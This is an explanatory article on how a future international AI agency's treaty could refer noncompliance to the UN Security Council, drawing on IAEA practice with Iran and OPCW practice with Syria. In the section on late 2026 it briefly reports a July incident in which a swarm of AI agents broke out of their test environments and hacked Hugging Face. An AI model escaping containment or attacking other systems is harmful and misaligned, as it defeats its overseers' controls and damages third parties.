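# Referral clauses linking an international AI agency to the UN Security Council

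## What a referral clause does and what the Security Council can do with one

A referral clause is a treaty article under which a case of noncompliance goes to the United Nations Security Council. Negotiators have put such clauses into nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties, largely because an agency that inspects states can discover a breach but has few means of ending it. The Council has the legal power to order sanctions or authorise force. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the UN General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms.

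Most experience with referral comes from agencies that police weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose board reported Iran to the Council in September 2026, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies that states destroy their chemical weapons and do not make new ones. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) is meant to police a ban on nuclear explosions with a worldwide network of sensors, but its treaty is not yet in force and only a preparatory commission is at work. All three are treaty-based agencies, meaning that their member states founded each one by a treaty separate from the UN Charter. An AI agency, meaning a future international body that would verify compliance with an agreement on advanced AI, could take the same form.

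### From a breach to enforcement

A referral that runs its full course passes through seven steps.

1. Detection. An inspector, a sensor, a whistleblower or another state's intelligence service picks up signs of a breach.
2. Finding. Someone with the authority to do so decides that the signs amount to a breach. A formal decision of this kind by a treaty body is a noncompliance finding. The facts usually come from the secretariat, the agency's permanent staff under a director general. The verdict usually comes from the governing body, the member states that take the agency's political decisions.
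3. Decision to refer. The governing body decides whether to report the case. Some clauses leave it a choice. Others impose a duty once a trigger has occurred, the trigger being the event or decision on which the report depends.
4. Transmission. The agency sends its report to New York, by a route that it has normally settled with the UN in a relationship agreement, a treaty on how the two organisations report and cooperate.
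5. Agenda. The Council agrees to take the matter up.
6. Council decision. The Council recommends, investigates, demands, punishes or does nothing.
7. Enforcement. States carry out what the Council decided, for instance by freezing assets or stopping shipments.

The treaty governs a case until it is transmitted to the Security Council, and the UN Charter governs it from the Council's agenda onward. The case can fail at any stage. From outside, a governing body's refusal to make a finding looks much the same as a veto, since neither leads to sanctions. Better treaty drafting might prevent such a refusal, but it can do very little about a veto.

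### The Council's powers

Under Article 24 of the United Nations Charter, UN members give the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they agree to carry out its decisions. A Council decision therefore binds every UN member, including those that voted against it and those that never joined the treaty the case came from. An AI treaty by itself would bind only the countries that joined it, but a UN member that stayed out would still have to carry out the Council's decisions.

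The Council's relevant powers are in two chapters of the UN Charter. Under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, Article 34 allows the Council to investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to friction between states, to determine whether it endangers peace. The Council can also recommend procedures or terms of settlement.

Before the Council can use its coercive powers under Chapter VII, Article 39 requires it to determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council decides case by case. A finding that a state has not complied with an AI treaty does not settle the question, because a state could breach the treaty by failing to declare a data centre and threaten nobody. The Council could also find a threat to the peace in the conduct of a state that never joined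 the treaty and has broken no commitment.

Once it has made that determination, the Council may under Article 41 order measures short of force, such as completely or partially interrupting economic relations, transport and communications, or breaking diplomatic ties. The list is open-ended, and an embargo on AI chips or a ban on renting computing power to a state would fit within it. If such measures are inadequate, or would be, Article 42 permits action by air, sea or land forces. The drafters of 1945 expected governments to place troops at the Council's disposal through special agreements under Article 43, but governments never concluded any, so the Council authorises willing states to act instead. Diplomats call all these kinds of binding action Chapter VII measures. Before deciding on anything else, the Council may also use Article 40 to call on the parties to comply with provisional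 measures that keep the situation from getting worse. In an AI case, these could include halting a training run while inspectors investigate.

Article 2(7) of the UN Charter protects domestic jurisdiction but makes an express exception for enforcement under Chapter VII, so a government could not block such enforcement by arguing that what its companies do in their own data centres is a domestic matter. Article 48 requires UN members to carry out Council decisions both directly and through the international agencies to which they belong. If the Council demanded an inspection, states on an AI agency's governing body would therefore have to support it there. Under Article 103, Charter obligations prevail over obligations under any other treaty. If an AI treaty guaranteed its parties access to advanced chips and the Council then imposed a chip embargo on one of them, the embargo would override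 the guarantee.

### Nine votes and the veto

Under Article 27, a procedural decision, about how the Council conducts its business, needs the votes of any nine of the fifteen members. Every other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gives each permanent member a veto.

In practice, the Council reads its voting rules more loosely than they are written, and a permanent member vetoes a resolution only by voting against it. Sievers and Daws record on the companion website to *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* that the Council adopted resolution 2504 in 2020 with one permanent member voting in favour and the other four abstaining. A permanent member that dislikes a referral but does not want to be seen defending the accused can therefore abstain.

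Adopting the agenda is a procedural matter, so no permanent member can keep an agency's report off it alone. Any seven members can, by voting against adoption or abstaining, because that leaves only eight votes in favor and nine are needed. Under the United Nations text of the Council's rules from 1946, the Secretary-General draws up a provisional agenda and the Council's president approves it. Members receive it at least three days before the meeting or, in urgent circumstances, with the notice of the meeting. Its first item is always the adoption of the agenda. The rules are still titled "provisional", but Sievers and Daws find that the Council regularly follows the main ones, including this one.

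The veto applies to the Council's substantive decisions. Permanent members cast 320 vetoes from the UN's founding to the end of 2025, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the research organisation Security Council Report. The Soviet Union and later Russia cast 155 of these and the United States 94, while France and the United Kingdom have cast none since December 1989. Vetoes have become more frequent, with 47 in the ten years from 2015 to 2024, compared with 36 in the previous twenty-five years.

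The great powers made the veto a condition of founding the UN. In a joint statement at the San Francisco conference of 1945, they argued that they could not be expected to take on duties as serious as keeping the peace because of a decision they had not agreed with. Senator Tom Connally, a US delegate, told the doubters that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy of the draft. Abolishing the veto now would require an amendment under Article 108, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

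The Charter limits the veto in one way, by requiring any party to a dispute, even a permanent member, to abstain from decisions under Chapter VI. According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014), the rule applies when the decision is not procedural, it falls under Chapter VI (or under a provision on regional settlement), a dispute exists, and the Council member is a party to it. The rule does not cover Chapter VII decisions, and it has fallen out of use even within Chapter VI. Only six states have abstained on this ground, the last of them Argentina in June 1960, and no Council member raised the rule when Russia vetoed a Chapter VI draft on Ukraine in early 2014. Russia's full invasion of Ukraine has renewed interest in it. *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council* (Kato, 2025) proposes a reading of the article meant to bring the rule back into use,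 and Security Council Report includes revival among its options for living with the veto.

| What the Council votes on | Votes needed | Can one permanent member block it? | Must an accused state on the Council abstain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a report on the agenda | Nine | No | No |
| Investigation or recommendation under Chapter VI | Nine | Yes | Yes, if it is party to a "dispute", but the rule has lain unused since 1960 |
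| Chapter VII measures | Nine | Yes | No |

The middle row is perhaps the most interesting for an AI agency, because the abstention rule would in principle stop an accused permanent member from vetoing an investigation, though it could still veto sanctions. Much would depend on whether the case counted as a "dispute". In 1946 France and the United Kingdom objected when the Council's president ruled that they had a dispute with Lebanon and Syria, and they abstained while reserving their position on that question. A treaty could provide that a contested noncompliance finding is a dispute between the accused state and the other parties. The Council would not have to accept that label, but the accused state would find it awkward to deny after signing the treaty.

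### What drafters can settle and what they cannot

A treaty binds the states that join it and the agency they create. It can require the agency to report by a set deadline and specify what evidence the report must include. It can also oblige the parties to cooperate with any investigation that the Council orders. Under Article 102 of the Charter, no party may invoke an unregistered treaty before a UN organ, so the parties to an AI agreement could not rely on it in the Council unless it was registered with the UN.

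The Council is not a party to the treaty, so a referral clause cannot make it meet, place the report on its agenda, find a threat to the peace or impose measures. The clause cannot remove the veto either. The permanent members could promise in an AI treaty not to use the veto against a referral, and a state that broke the promise would breach that treaty. Its negative vote would still defeat the draft resolution, because the Council counts votes under Article 27 of the UN Charter.

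Existing promises of restraint are not encouraging. Security Council Report describes two, both voluntary and limited to mass atrocities. France launched one with Mexico in 2015, and no other permanent member has joined it. The other is a code of conduct supported by 130 states, including France and the United Kingdom but not China, Russia or the United States.

A more basic doubt about referral clauses is that the Council does not need them. Under Article 35, any UN member may bring it a dispute or a dangerous situation, and a non-member may bring a dispute to which it is a party if it accepts the Charter's duties of peaceful settlement. The General Assembly may also draw the Council's attention to a situation, as may the Secretary-General under Article 99. The Council imposed its only two sanctions regimes of the Cold War, sanctions on Southern Rhodesia in 1966 and an arms embargo on South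 Africa in 1977, without a referral from any inspection agency.

A referral clause therefore adds mostly to the treaty system, not to the Council's powers. A state that complains under Article 35 is an interested party, often a rival, and its evidence may come from intelligence it will not disclose. A finding by an agency that has sent inspectors and given the accused state a chance to reply is harder to dismiss. A duty to report also spares individual governments from having to be the accuser, and it makes failing to report a breach in itself. However, if states come to treat the agency's finding as the proper first step, a slow or divided governing body can delay a case that any one of them could have taken to the Council the same day.

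Since April 2022, the General Assembly has had a standing instruction to meet within ten working days of any Security Council veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the same situation. The state that cast the veto is listed as the first speaker. It does not have to explain its vote, but every permanent member in that position had chosen to speak by the time of Security Council Report's study. The instruction does not apply if a draft's sponsors expect a veto and never put the draft to a vote.

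### Where AI stands in late 2026

No agency has the power to find a state in breach of an AI agreement and report it to the Council, and treaties that would create one exist only as drafts. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up two much weaker bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, whose appointment UN Secretary-General Guterres announced in New Delhi in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for all governments. At its first full session, in Geneva in July 2026, the Panel presented a preliminary report warning that safeguards were falling behind the technology, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

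Neither body inspects states or rules on their conduct. The Panel comes closest to the detection step. In September 2026 it published an account of how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments that July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the account describes an incident at a company and does not accuse any state.

The Council has begun to discuss such risks, but its members do not agree that they fall within its remit. At a debate in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States would "totally reject" centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies, as Klare (2025) reports in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. That December, four Council members issued a joint statement on AI and peace. In *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, Allison Pytlak of the Stimson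 Center interprets its careful wording as a sign that UN members are divided over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by the Center on International Cooperation, describes the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from the most capable systems, held on 23 September 2026. France argued that AI spreads expertise usable for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which would bring it within the Council's remit. Kratsios repeated the American warning against a drift toward global governance, and China took the opposite position. The United States might still allow action against a particular danger while opposing a standing regime, especially if the danger were in a rival's laboratory. But the two leading AI powers both hold a veto, and each could use it to protect itself.

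On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres pressed for something firmer. He called on member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists its elements as shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot manage all this alone. The list includes no procedure for noncompliance and no route to the Council.

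Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the next day Guterres told the Council it had a special duty to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace, and asked for common methods to evaluate and verify risks. An AFP story carried by The Express Tribune described international regulation as largely unrealistic while the United States and China compete for the lead. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the year he asked for will run under his successor. Member states had not yet chosen that successor in late November.

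## Referral by an agency's board under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute

Between 1991 and 2011 the IAEA's Board of Governors reported six states to the Security Council, and in September 2026 it reported one of them, Iran, for a second time. The Board's authority to do this comes from Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the 1956 treaty that founded the agency. Although the article is worded as a series of duties, the Board has left some breaches unreported, reported others within days and delayed reporting one for more than a year.

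### What the clause requires

The agency's inspectors check whether a state is keeping its safeguards agreement. Safeguards are the inspections, records and measurements the agency uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Inspectors who find noncompliance must report it to the Director General, who must pass the report at once to the Board, a body of 35 governments. The Board must call on the state to remedy at once "any non-compliance which it finds to have occurred", and must report the noncompliance to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

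The measures that follow are optional. If the state does not correct the violation "within a reasonable time", the Board may cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference, where all members sit, may also suspend a persistent violator's rights by a two-thirds majority on the Board's recommendation. The drafters were thinking of countries that obtained reactors or uranium through the agency, and the article still refers to the "recipient State". Such penalties mean little to a government that builds its own centrifuges, so in a serious case most of the pressure has to come from the report to the UN.

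The "reasonable time" in Article XII.C applies to the penalties, and the article does not require the Board to wait for it to pass before reporting non-compliance. The article also sets no deadline for that report. The Director General must act "thereupon" and the offending state "forthwith", but no such word governs the Board's report.

The General Conference, which represents all member states, approves the agency's other reports to the UN, but Article V exempts reports under Article XII.C. Each Board member has one vote, and a referral needs a simple majority of those present and voting, not counting abstentions. Two-thirds of the members must be present. The outgoing Board reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, which in practice keeps all five permanent members of the Security Council on the Board, but none of them has a veto there.

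### Two other triggers

Article III.B.4 of the Statute is broader than Article XII.C because it applies even if no one has broken an agreement. The agency "shall notify" the Security Council if the agency's work gives rise to "questions that are within the competence of the Security Council". The article also expressly allows the agency to use its Article XII.C powers, so the Board can rely on both provisions at once.

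The third trigger is in paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the model for the safeguards agreements that countries without nuclear weapons conclude under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). If the agency is "not able to verify" that all nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, the Board "may make the reports" that Article XII.C provides for. The Board must first consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

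| Provision | What the Board must conclude | Wording on the report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article XII.C | The state has not complied | "shall report" | All IAEA members, Security Council, General Assembly |
| Article III.B.4 | The agency's work has raised a question for the Council | "shall notify" | Security Council |
| INFCIRC/153, paragraph 19 | The agency cannot verify that no material was diverted | "may make the reports" | As under Article XII.C |

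John Carlson, a safeguards specialist, argues that the word "may" confirms the Board's power to act on unresolved suspicion, rather than permitting it to stay silent. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, draws on a history of the negotiations to explain that the drafters did not expect inspectors to catch a state with a bomb and wanted the Board to have this power. On this reading, a Board that goes on to find noncompliance must still report it. The history calls for some caution because American participants wrote it and the agency's official records of the talks are not available, although negotiators from other countries reviewed it.

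Paragraph 19 also changes what the Board has to prove. Under Article XII.C, the Board must conclude that a breach occurred, but the Statute sets no standard of proof. Carlson considers the balance of probabilities the usual standard in international fact-finding. Under paragraph 19, the Board need only find that the agency cannot rule out diversion. In Carlson's view, once inspectors discover undeclared material, the state bears the burden of explaining it. Article III.B.4 requires no proof of wrongdoing, only a judgement that the matter is one for the Security Council. Paragraph 19 may be the closest precedent for AI, because even with access to a data centre, inspectors may be unable to establish what its chips have been computing.

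"Not able to verify" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a state has blocked the inspectors, or that the inspectors have done their work but cannot give a clean result. In the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, prefers the second, wider meaning. Of the five cases that the Board had reported when he wrote, only three involved a refusal to cooperate.

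### Where the Board's discretion comes from

Some of the selection happens before a case reaches the Board. Safeguards violations are common, and most appear only in an annual report on safeguards, if at all. The Statute gives no guidance on which violations warrant a separate report, so the safeguards department developed its own tests. According to Jenkins, it has considered whether the violation made the agreement unworkable, whether it suggested actual or possible diversion, and whether there was any sign of an interest in weapons. In the mid-2000s, the Director General insisted that staff avoid the word "noncompliance" and use synonyms such as "breach of the obligation to comply".

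The Board must then decide what counts as noncompliance, which neither the Statute nor the model agreement defines. Carlson equates it with a material breach, meaning the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Board members have been more pragmatic. According to Jenkins, they have mainly asked whether the Council needs to know, which depends on whether the breach bears on international peace and security. He finds that the cases the Board reported to the Council involved activity connected with making fissile material (the explosive ingredient of a bomb), material kept outside safeguards, concealment, deliberate conduct, and at least grounds to suspect that the state wanted the capacity to build weapons. Members did not insist on proof of any of these.

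Critics want a firmer standard for referral. In 2009 an international commission on nuclear disarmament urged the agency to keep to technical criteria and leave the political consequences to the Council. Carlson thinks unclear terms could damage the system's credibility. He recommends that the agency and its members agree on what the terms mean, though he does not want a mechanical rule.

Jenkins considers a precise definition dangerous. A majority could refuse to report an alarming case because it fell just outside the wording, and no drafter can foresee every form a violation might take. Governments would also have less room for diplomacy. He is equally wary of letting the Director General decide. Before the Board's vote on Iran in September 2005, Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, openly wanted to prevent a finding. Jenkins thinks there would probably have been no finding if the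 decision had been ElBaradei's.

Jenkins is a former envoy defending the discretion that envoys have, but the ElBaradei example still casts doubt on the assumption that an agency's staff will be less political than its governments. Jenkins instead proposes treating past cases as something like case law. He admits that the Board does not explain its reasons, so governments can read the same precedent in different ways.

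### The Board's decisions

| State | Date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Finding and report |
| Romania | 1992 | Finding and report |
| North Korea | 1993 | Finding and report |
| Libya | 2004 | Finding and report |
| Iran | 24 September 2005 | Finding, report deferred |
| Iran | February 2006 | Report |
| Syria | 2011 | Finding and report |
| Iran | 12 June 2025 | Finding, report deferred (19 for, 3 against, 11 abstaining) |
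| Iran | 9 September 2026 | Report (23 for, 3 against, 8 abstaining) |

Carlson gives the years of the findings up to 2011, though he puts Iran's in 2006, when the Board reported it.

None of the six states is a permanent member of the Council, largely because the NPT requires comprehensive safeguards only of countries without nuclear weapons. The record therefore contains no example of a board finding a veto-holding power in breach, which an AI agency might have to do early on.

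### South Korea and Egypt

The inspectors reported two more cases in which the Board made no finding of non-compliance. In 2004 they reported that South Koreans had produced small quantities of fissile material over an extended period, in undeclared experiments with undeclared nuclear material. Some officials had at first acted in ways that could be seen as concealment. Board members expressed concern but accepted the government's assurance that it had not known about the experiments. They also gave weight to the end of the experiments and the lack of evidence that the government wanted a weapons capability. In 2005 the inspectors reported comparable failures in Egypt, and the Board again made no finding. Carlson attributes both cases to weak national oversight, including poor training and regulators without enough independence.

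This looks inconsistent because the cases that the Board did report also involved undeclared material, work on fissile material and signs of concealment. South Korea is an ally of the United States and Egypt is a close partner, and a Board that gives no reasons cannot easily dispel the suspicion of favouritism.

Jenkins defends the Board's judgement in the South Korean case, arguing that the case had no implications for peace and security and that later events have borne this out. But he grants that a formal finding would have been "systemically helpful", because it would have established that doubtful cases go to the Council too.

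That concession weakens the defence, and it applies to Egypt as well. The favourable facts explain why neither country deserved sanctions, but they do not justify leaving the Council uninformed. When the Board asked whether a breach endangered peace, it was also answering a question that Article 39 of the UN Charter leaves to the Council. However, a low threshold for referral gives governments less reason to admit a lapse, because they expect every lapse to be reported to the Council.

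### Iran from 2003 to 2006

Iran's first case established that the Board could find a state in noncompliance and report it to the Security Council later. An exile group revealed secret Iranian facilities in August 2002, and inspectors then found a series of violations. In October 2003 Iran promised France, Germany and the United Kingdom that it would suspend uranium enrichment. The Board was satisfied with that outcome and made no finding in November. Iran resumed uranium conversion in August 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) recounts that the Board found Iran in noncompliance that September but gave it more time, and reported it in February 2006, after Iran had announced that it would restart centrifuge research.

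The 2005 resolution relied on both Article XII.C and Article III.B.4. According to Jenkins, the Board had reported every earlier case within days of finding non-compliance. This time it delayed the report to put pressure on Iran, which it could do because the Statute sets no deadline. The threat of a report gave governments leverage, but it did not stop Iran's centrifuge work.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

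Twenty years later the Board did the same again. In its resolution of 12 June 2025, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it invoked all three triggers in separate paragraphs:

- Under Article XII.C, it found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities amounted to noncompliance.
- Under the article of Iran's agreement that corresponds to paragraph 19, it found that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion.
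- Under Article III.B.4, it found that the Director General's inability to confirm that the programme was exclusively peaceful raised questions for the Council.

The Board then said it would decide later when to send the "report required under Article XII.C" and what to put in it, acknowledging by the word "required" that it had a duty to report. Nineteen members voted in favour, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, eleven abstained and two did not vote, according to Chronicle India's *IAEA Finds Iran in Non-Compliance with Nuclear Obligations* (2025). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States soon joined, and Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed facilities.

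On 20 November 2025 the IAEA Board adopted another resolution under the same title, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The Board recalled the June finding but again made no report under Article XII.C. It asked the Director General to send his quarterly reports on Iran to the Council in parallel, which entitled the Council to the agency's technical account months before it received a formal report of noncompliance.

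The Board made its finding of noncompliance in 2025 and did not make a new one in its resolution of 10 June 2026. In that resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of United Nations* (2026), adopted by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, the Board "recalls" the 2025 finding. However, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026, and IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) refers to findings in both years. The confusion is understandable, because the Board also regretted in 2026 that Iran had not remedied its noncompliance, "including" its refusal to let inspectors verify previously declared uranium. That complaint arose only after the bombing, and the Board attached it to the 2025 finding without ruling on it separately.

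The board finally voted to report Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, with 23 votes in favour, 8 abstentions, and Russia, China and Niger against. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, quotes the operative passage, which asks the Director General to report the new resolution and the earlier ones to the agency's members, the Council and the General Assembly. According to IntelliNews, he was also to send them his latest report on Iran.

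France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, which proposed the resolution, presented the report as an overdue formality. Their joint speech, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), describes it as a "mandatory obligation" and lists the meetings since June 2025 at which the Board had postponed it. A companion statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), calls it a "procedural step" and credits the Board with patience for postponing it. The obligation and the praise for delay are hard to reconcile unless "mandatory" meant only that the Board had to report eventually. Otherwise, the Board had been neglecting its duty for more than a year with the approval of the same four governments, which had welcomed the June 2025 resolution.

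The Board may have gained support by waiting. Its membership changes only at the General Conference each autumn, so the same 35 governments were voting when support rose from 19 votes in November 2025 to 23 the following September. Iran's continued refusal to admit inspectors probably persuaded them as much as the Board's patience did.

### The claim that the report had no legal basis

According to the Arms Control Association, Russia, China and Iran condemned the decision in a joint statement, objecting that it "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter. The legal objection rests on several arguments, some better than others.

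In the *China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), published by Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, the three governments maintain that the Security Council's resolution on the 2015 nuclear deal expired in October 2025. They also regard as void the European move to trigger "snapback", a procedure that automatically restores older UN sanctions. Even if they are right, this affects only the agency's reporting on those Council resolutions. The report under Article XII.C rests on the Statute and on Iran's safeguards agreement, and neither depends on the nuclear deal.

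Iran also denies that there was any noncompliance to report. Its foreign ministry spokesman told state television that the American and Israeli attacks had caused the supposed violations, according to IntelliNews. The dates do not support this for the 2025 finding, which concerned Iran's conduct from 2019 onward and came a day before the first strike. The argument is stronger against the later complaint about access. Iran's ambassador to the agency called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". The four sponsors replied that the agency itself saw no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors away. Carlson explains that safeguards agreements let a state limit access temporarily on safety grounds, but the state must promptly arrange with the agency another way for inspectors to do their job. Under that rule, Iran's refusal to engage is harder to defend than its closure of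 damaged buildings.

Iran argued in a speech to the Board, published by its mission to the UN in Vienna (2026), that Article XII.C sets a "substantive threshold" for a finding of noncompliance. The article contains no such words. Carlson's idea of a material breach would supply a threshold, but he considers a refusal to cooperate enough to meet it, and the Board found a prolonged failure to cooperate.

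Delay is perhaps the more awkward point for the sponsors. By September 2026 the finding was fifteen months old, and a war had changed most of the facts. The Statute sets no expiry date for a finding and no deadline for a report. The Director General's latest report, sent with the resolutions, gave the Council a current account, but the formal finding still concerned events before the war.

Under Article XVII, disputes over the Statute's interpretation go to the International Court of Justice if negotiation does not settle them, unless the parties agree on another method. The Board or the General Conference may also ask the Court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it. The article does not suspend a report to the Security Council while a dispute is pending, so a government that contests a finding may have to argue its case in court while the Council is already considering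 the matter.

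## Referral in grave cases under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the case of Syria

The IAEA's Board can threaten a self-sufficient state with little except a report to the UN Security Council. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, who finished their work in 1992, gave the OPCW penalties of its own and reserved referral to the Security Council for grave cases. The OPCW first suspended a member's rights in April 2021, when it suspended Syria's. By then the Security Council had been deadlocked over Syria's chemical weapons for more than four years.

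### Four measures and a shortcut

The OPCW has two political bodies. All 193 member states sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year. They elect 41 of their number to an Executive Council, which deals with compliance between those meetings. Most of what the two bodies can do about a breach is in Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*:

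1. Request. The Executive Council asks the state to put matters right by a set date.
2. Suspension. If the state misses the date, the Conference may restrict or suspend its rights under the treaty until it complies. It acts on the Executive Council's recommendation.
3. Collective measures. If a banned activity could do "serious damage" to the treaty's purpose, the Conference may recommend joint action by the member states.
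4. Referral. In cases of "particular gravity", the Conference "shall" bring the issue to the attention of the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, with relevant information and conclusions.

Only suspension depends on an earlier step, so the Conference could refer a sufficiently grave case at once, without trying the other measures first. The treaty forbids the Conference from depriving a party of its membership, so a government cannot escape inspection by getting itself expelled.

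Because a special session of the Conference can take 30 days to convene, Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *The Organization*, provides a faster route. Under paragraph 36, the Executive Council "shall" take a case of "particular gravity and urgency" directly to the General Assembly and the Security Council, and inform all member states at the same time. The paragraph covers "doubts or concerns" as well as established breaches, so the Executive Council could refer a strong suspicion, much as the IAEA's Board can when its inspectors cannot rule out diversion.

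Both referral provisions impose a duty to refer but do not define the condition that triggers it. The IAEA's Board must report any noncompliance it finds, so a government that wants to keep a case from the Security Council has to oppose the finding or stall the report. In the OPCW, the same government can accept that a breach occurred and argue that it was not especially grave, which makes an honest finding easier to support. Under such a rule, the IAEA's Board could have found South Korea in noncompliance in 2004 without reporting it to the Security Council. The drawback is that the rule also gives governments that oppose referral a respectable reason to keep a serious case within the OPCW.

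The treaty is vague about who makes the finding. Trapp, a chemist who advised the negotiators and later worked for the OPCW, recalls in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that some negotiators wanted each state to judge compliance for itself, while others expected the Executive Council to do it. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the Council has this power.

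Members have been reluctant to use Article XII against powerful states. Russia and the United States, the two largest possessors of chemical weapons, were both going to miss the final extended deadline for destroying their stockpiles. According to Trapp, delegates briefly discussed invoking Article XII and immediately rejected the idea as unwise and counterproductive. They chose a cooperative settlement instead, which kept the destruction going. But no one tested Article XII's escalating measures on these two permanent members of the Security Council, even though they had fallen behind on a central obligation of the treaty.

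### The urgent route needs more votes

| Body | What it must report | Majority | Effect of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | Any noncompliance it finds | More than half of those present and voting | None |
| OPCW Conference | Cases of "particular gravity" | Two-thirds of those present and voting | None |
| OPCW Executive Council | Cases of "particular gravity and urgency" | Two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes | Same as voting against |

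The Conference must first seek consensus. If it finds none, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and keeps trying to reach one. Members cannot lower either OPCW threshold by calling a referral procedural, because deciding to treat it that way requires the same two-thirds majority.

The IAEA board's votes on Iran would have failed under the Executive Council's rule and passed under the Conference's. The Executive Council's rule requires two-thirds of all members, which is 24 on the IAEA's board of 35. The noncompliance finding of June 2025 had 19 votes in favor and the report of September 2026 had 23. Both would have passed easily under the Conference's rule, since only three states voted against each.

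Trapp notes that commentators explain the Executive Council's rule by the need for prompt decisions on suspected breaches, which a consensus requirement could block. A two-thirds vote is quicker than consensus, but by counting abstentions as opposition, the drafters made the route for urgent cases harder to use than the ordinary one.

The drafters took the opposite approach with challenge inspections, which any member can demand at any site in another member state. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it. The drafters could have written the referral clause the same way, so that opponents would need the votes to block a referral.

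### The promise in Resolution 2118

Syria's chemical weapons came before the Security Council without a referral. On 21 August 2013, a poison gas attack killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Syria had not yet joined the Convention, so the OPCW had no breach by a member to report. Under the threat of American air strikes, Syria acceded on 14 September, the day Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to eliminate its arsenal.

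On 27 September the Executive Council set a timetable for the plan, and that evening all fifteen members of the UN Security Council endorsed it in *Resolution 2118* (2013). Syria had seven days to supply more details of its stockpile and thirty to submit a full declaration. It had to destroy its production equipment by 1 November, eliminate everything else by mid-2014, and let inspectors into any site.

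If the Director-General reported delay or a lack of cooperation, the Executive Council was to meet within 24 hours to consider a referral under paragraph 36, but it had no deadline for deciding on one. The Security Council also asked the Director-General to report to it every month through the UN Secretary-General, and asked both officials to report noncompliance "as needed", so a divided Executive Council could no longer keep a case from reaching the Security Council. The monthly reports have continued since, and the OPCW (2026) report for the month to 23 April 2026 was the 151st.

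Paragraph 21 backed the timetable with a threat. In it, the Security Council "decides", in the event of noncompliance or of any use of chemical weapons in Syria, "to impose measures under Chapter VII". The Security Council uses "decides" for binding orders, but a government would not have known how to carry out this decision, because the paragraph names no measure, target or date and does not settle who establishes that noncompliance has occurred.

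Paragraph 20 required all UN members to prohibit their nationals from procuring chemical weapons, or related equipment and technology, from Syria. Governments could start complying the same night. Paragraph 21, by contrast, concerned only what the Security Council itself would do later, and the Council would have to adopt another resolution to do it, which any permanent member could veto.

The UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2013), the record of the meeting, contains two incompatible readings of the resolution, which foreign ministers gave immediately after the vote. Russia's Sergey Lavrov said that the resolution did not fall under Chapter VII and allowed no automatic coercion. He said that the Security Council would investigate any violation and "stand ready" to act, and that violations would have to be "100 per cent proved". John Kerry, the US Secretary of State,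 said that his government had got the resolution it wanted, one that would be enforced, and that if Syria did not comply, the Security Council "will impose measures under Chapter VII".

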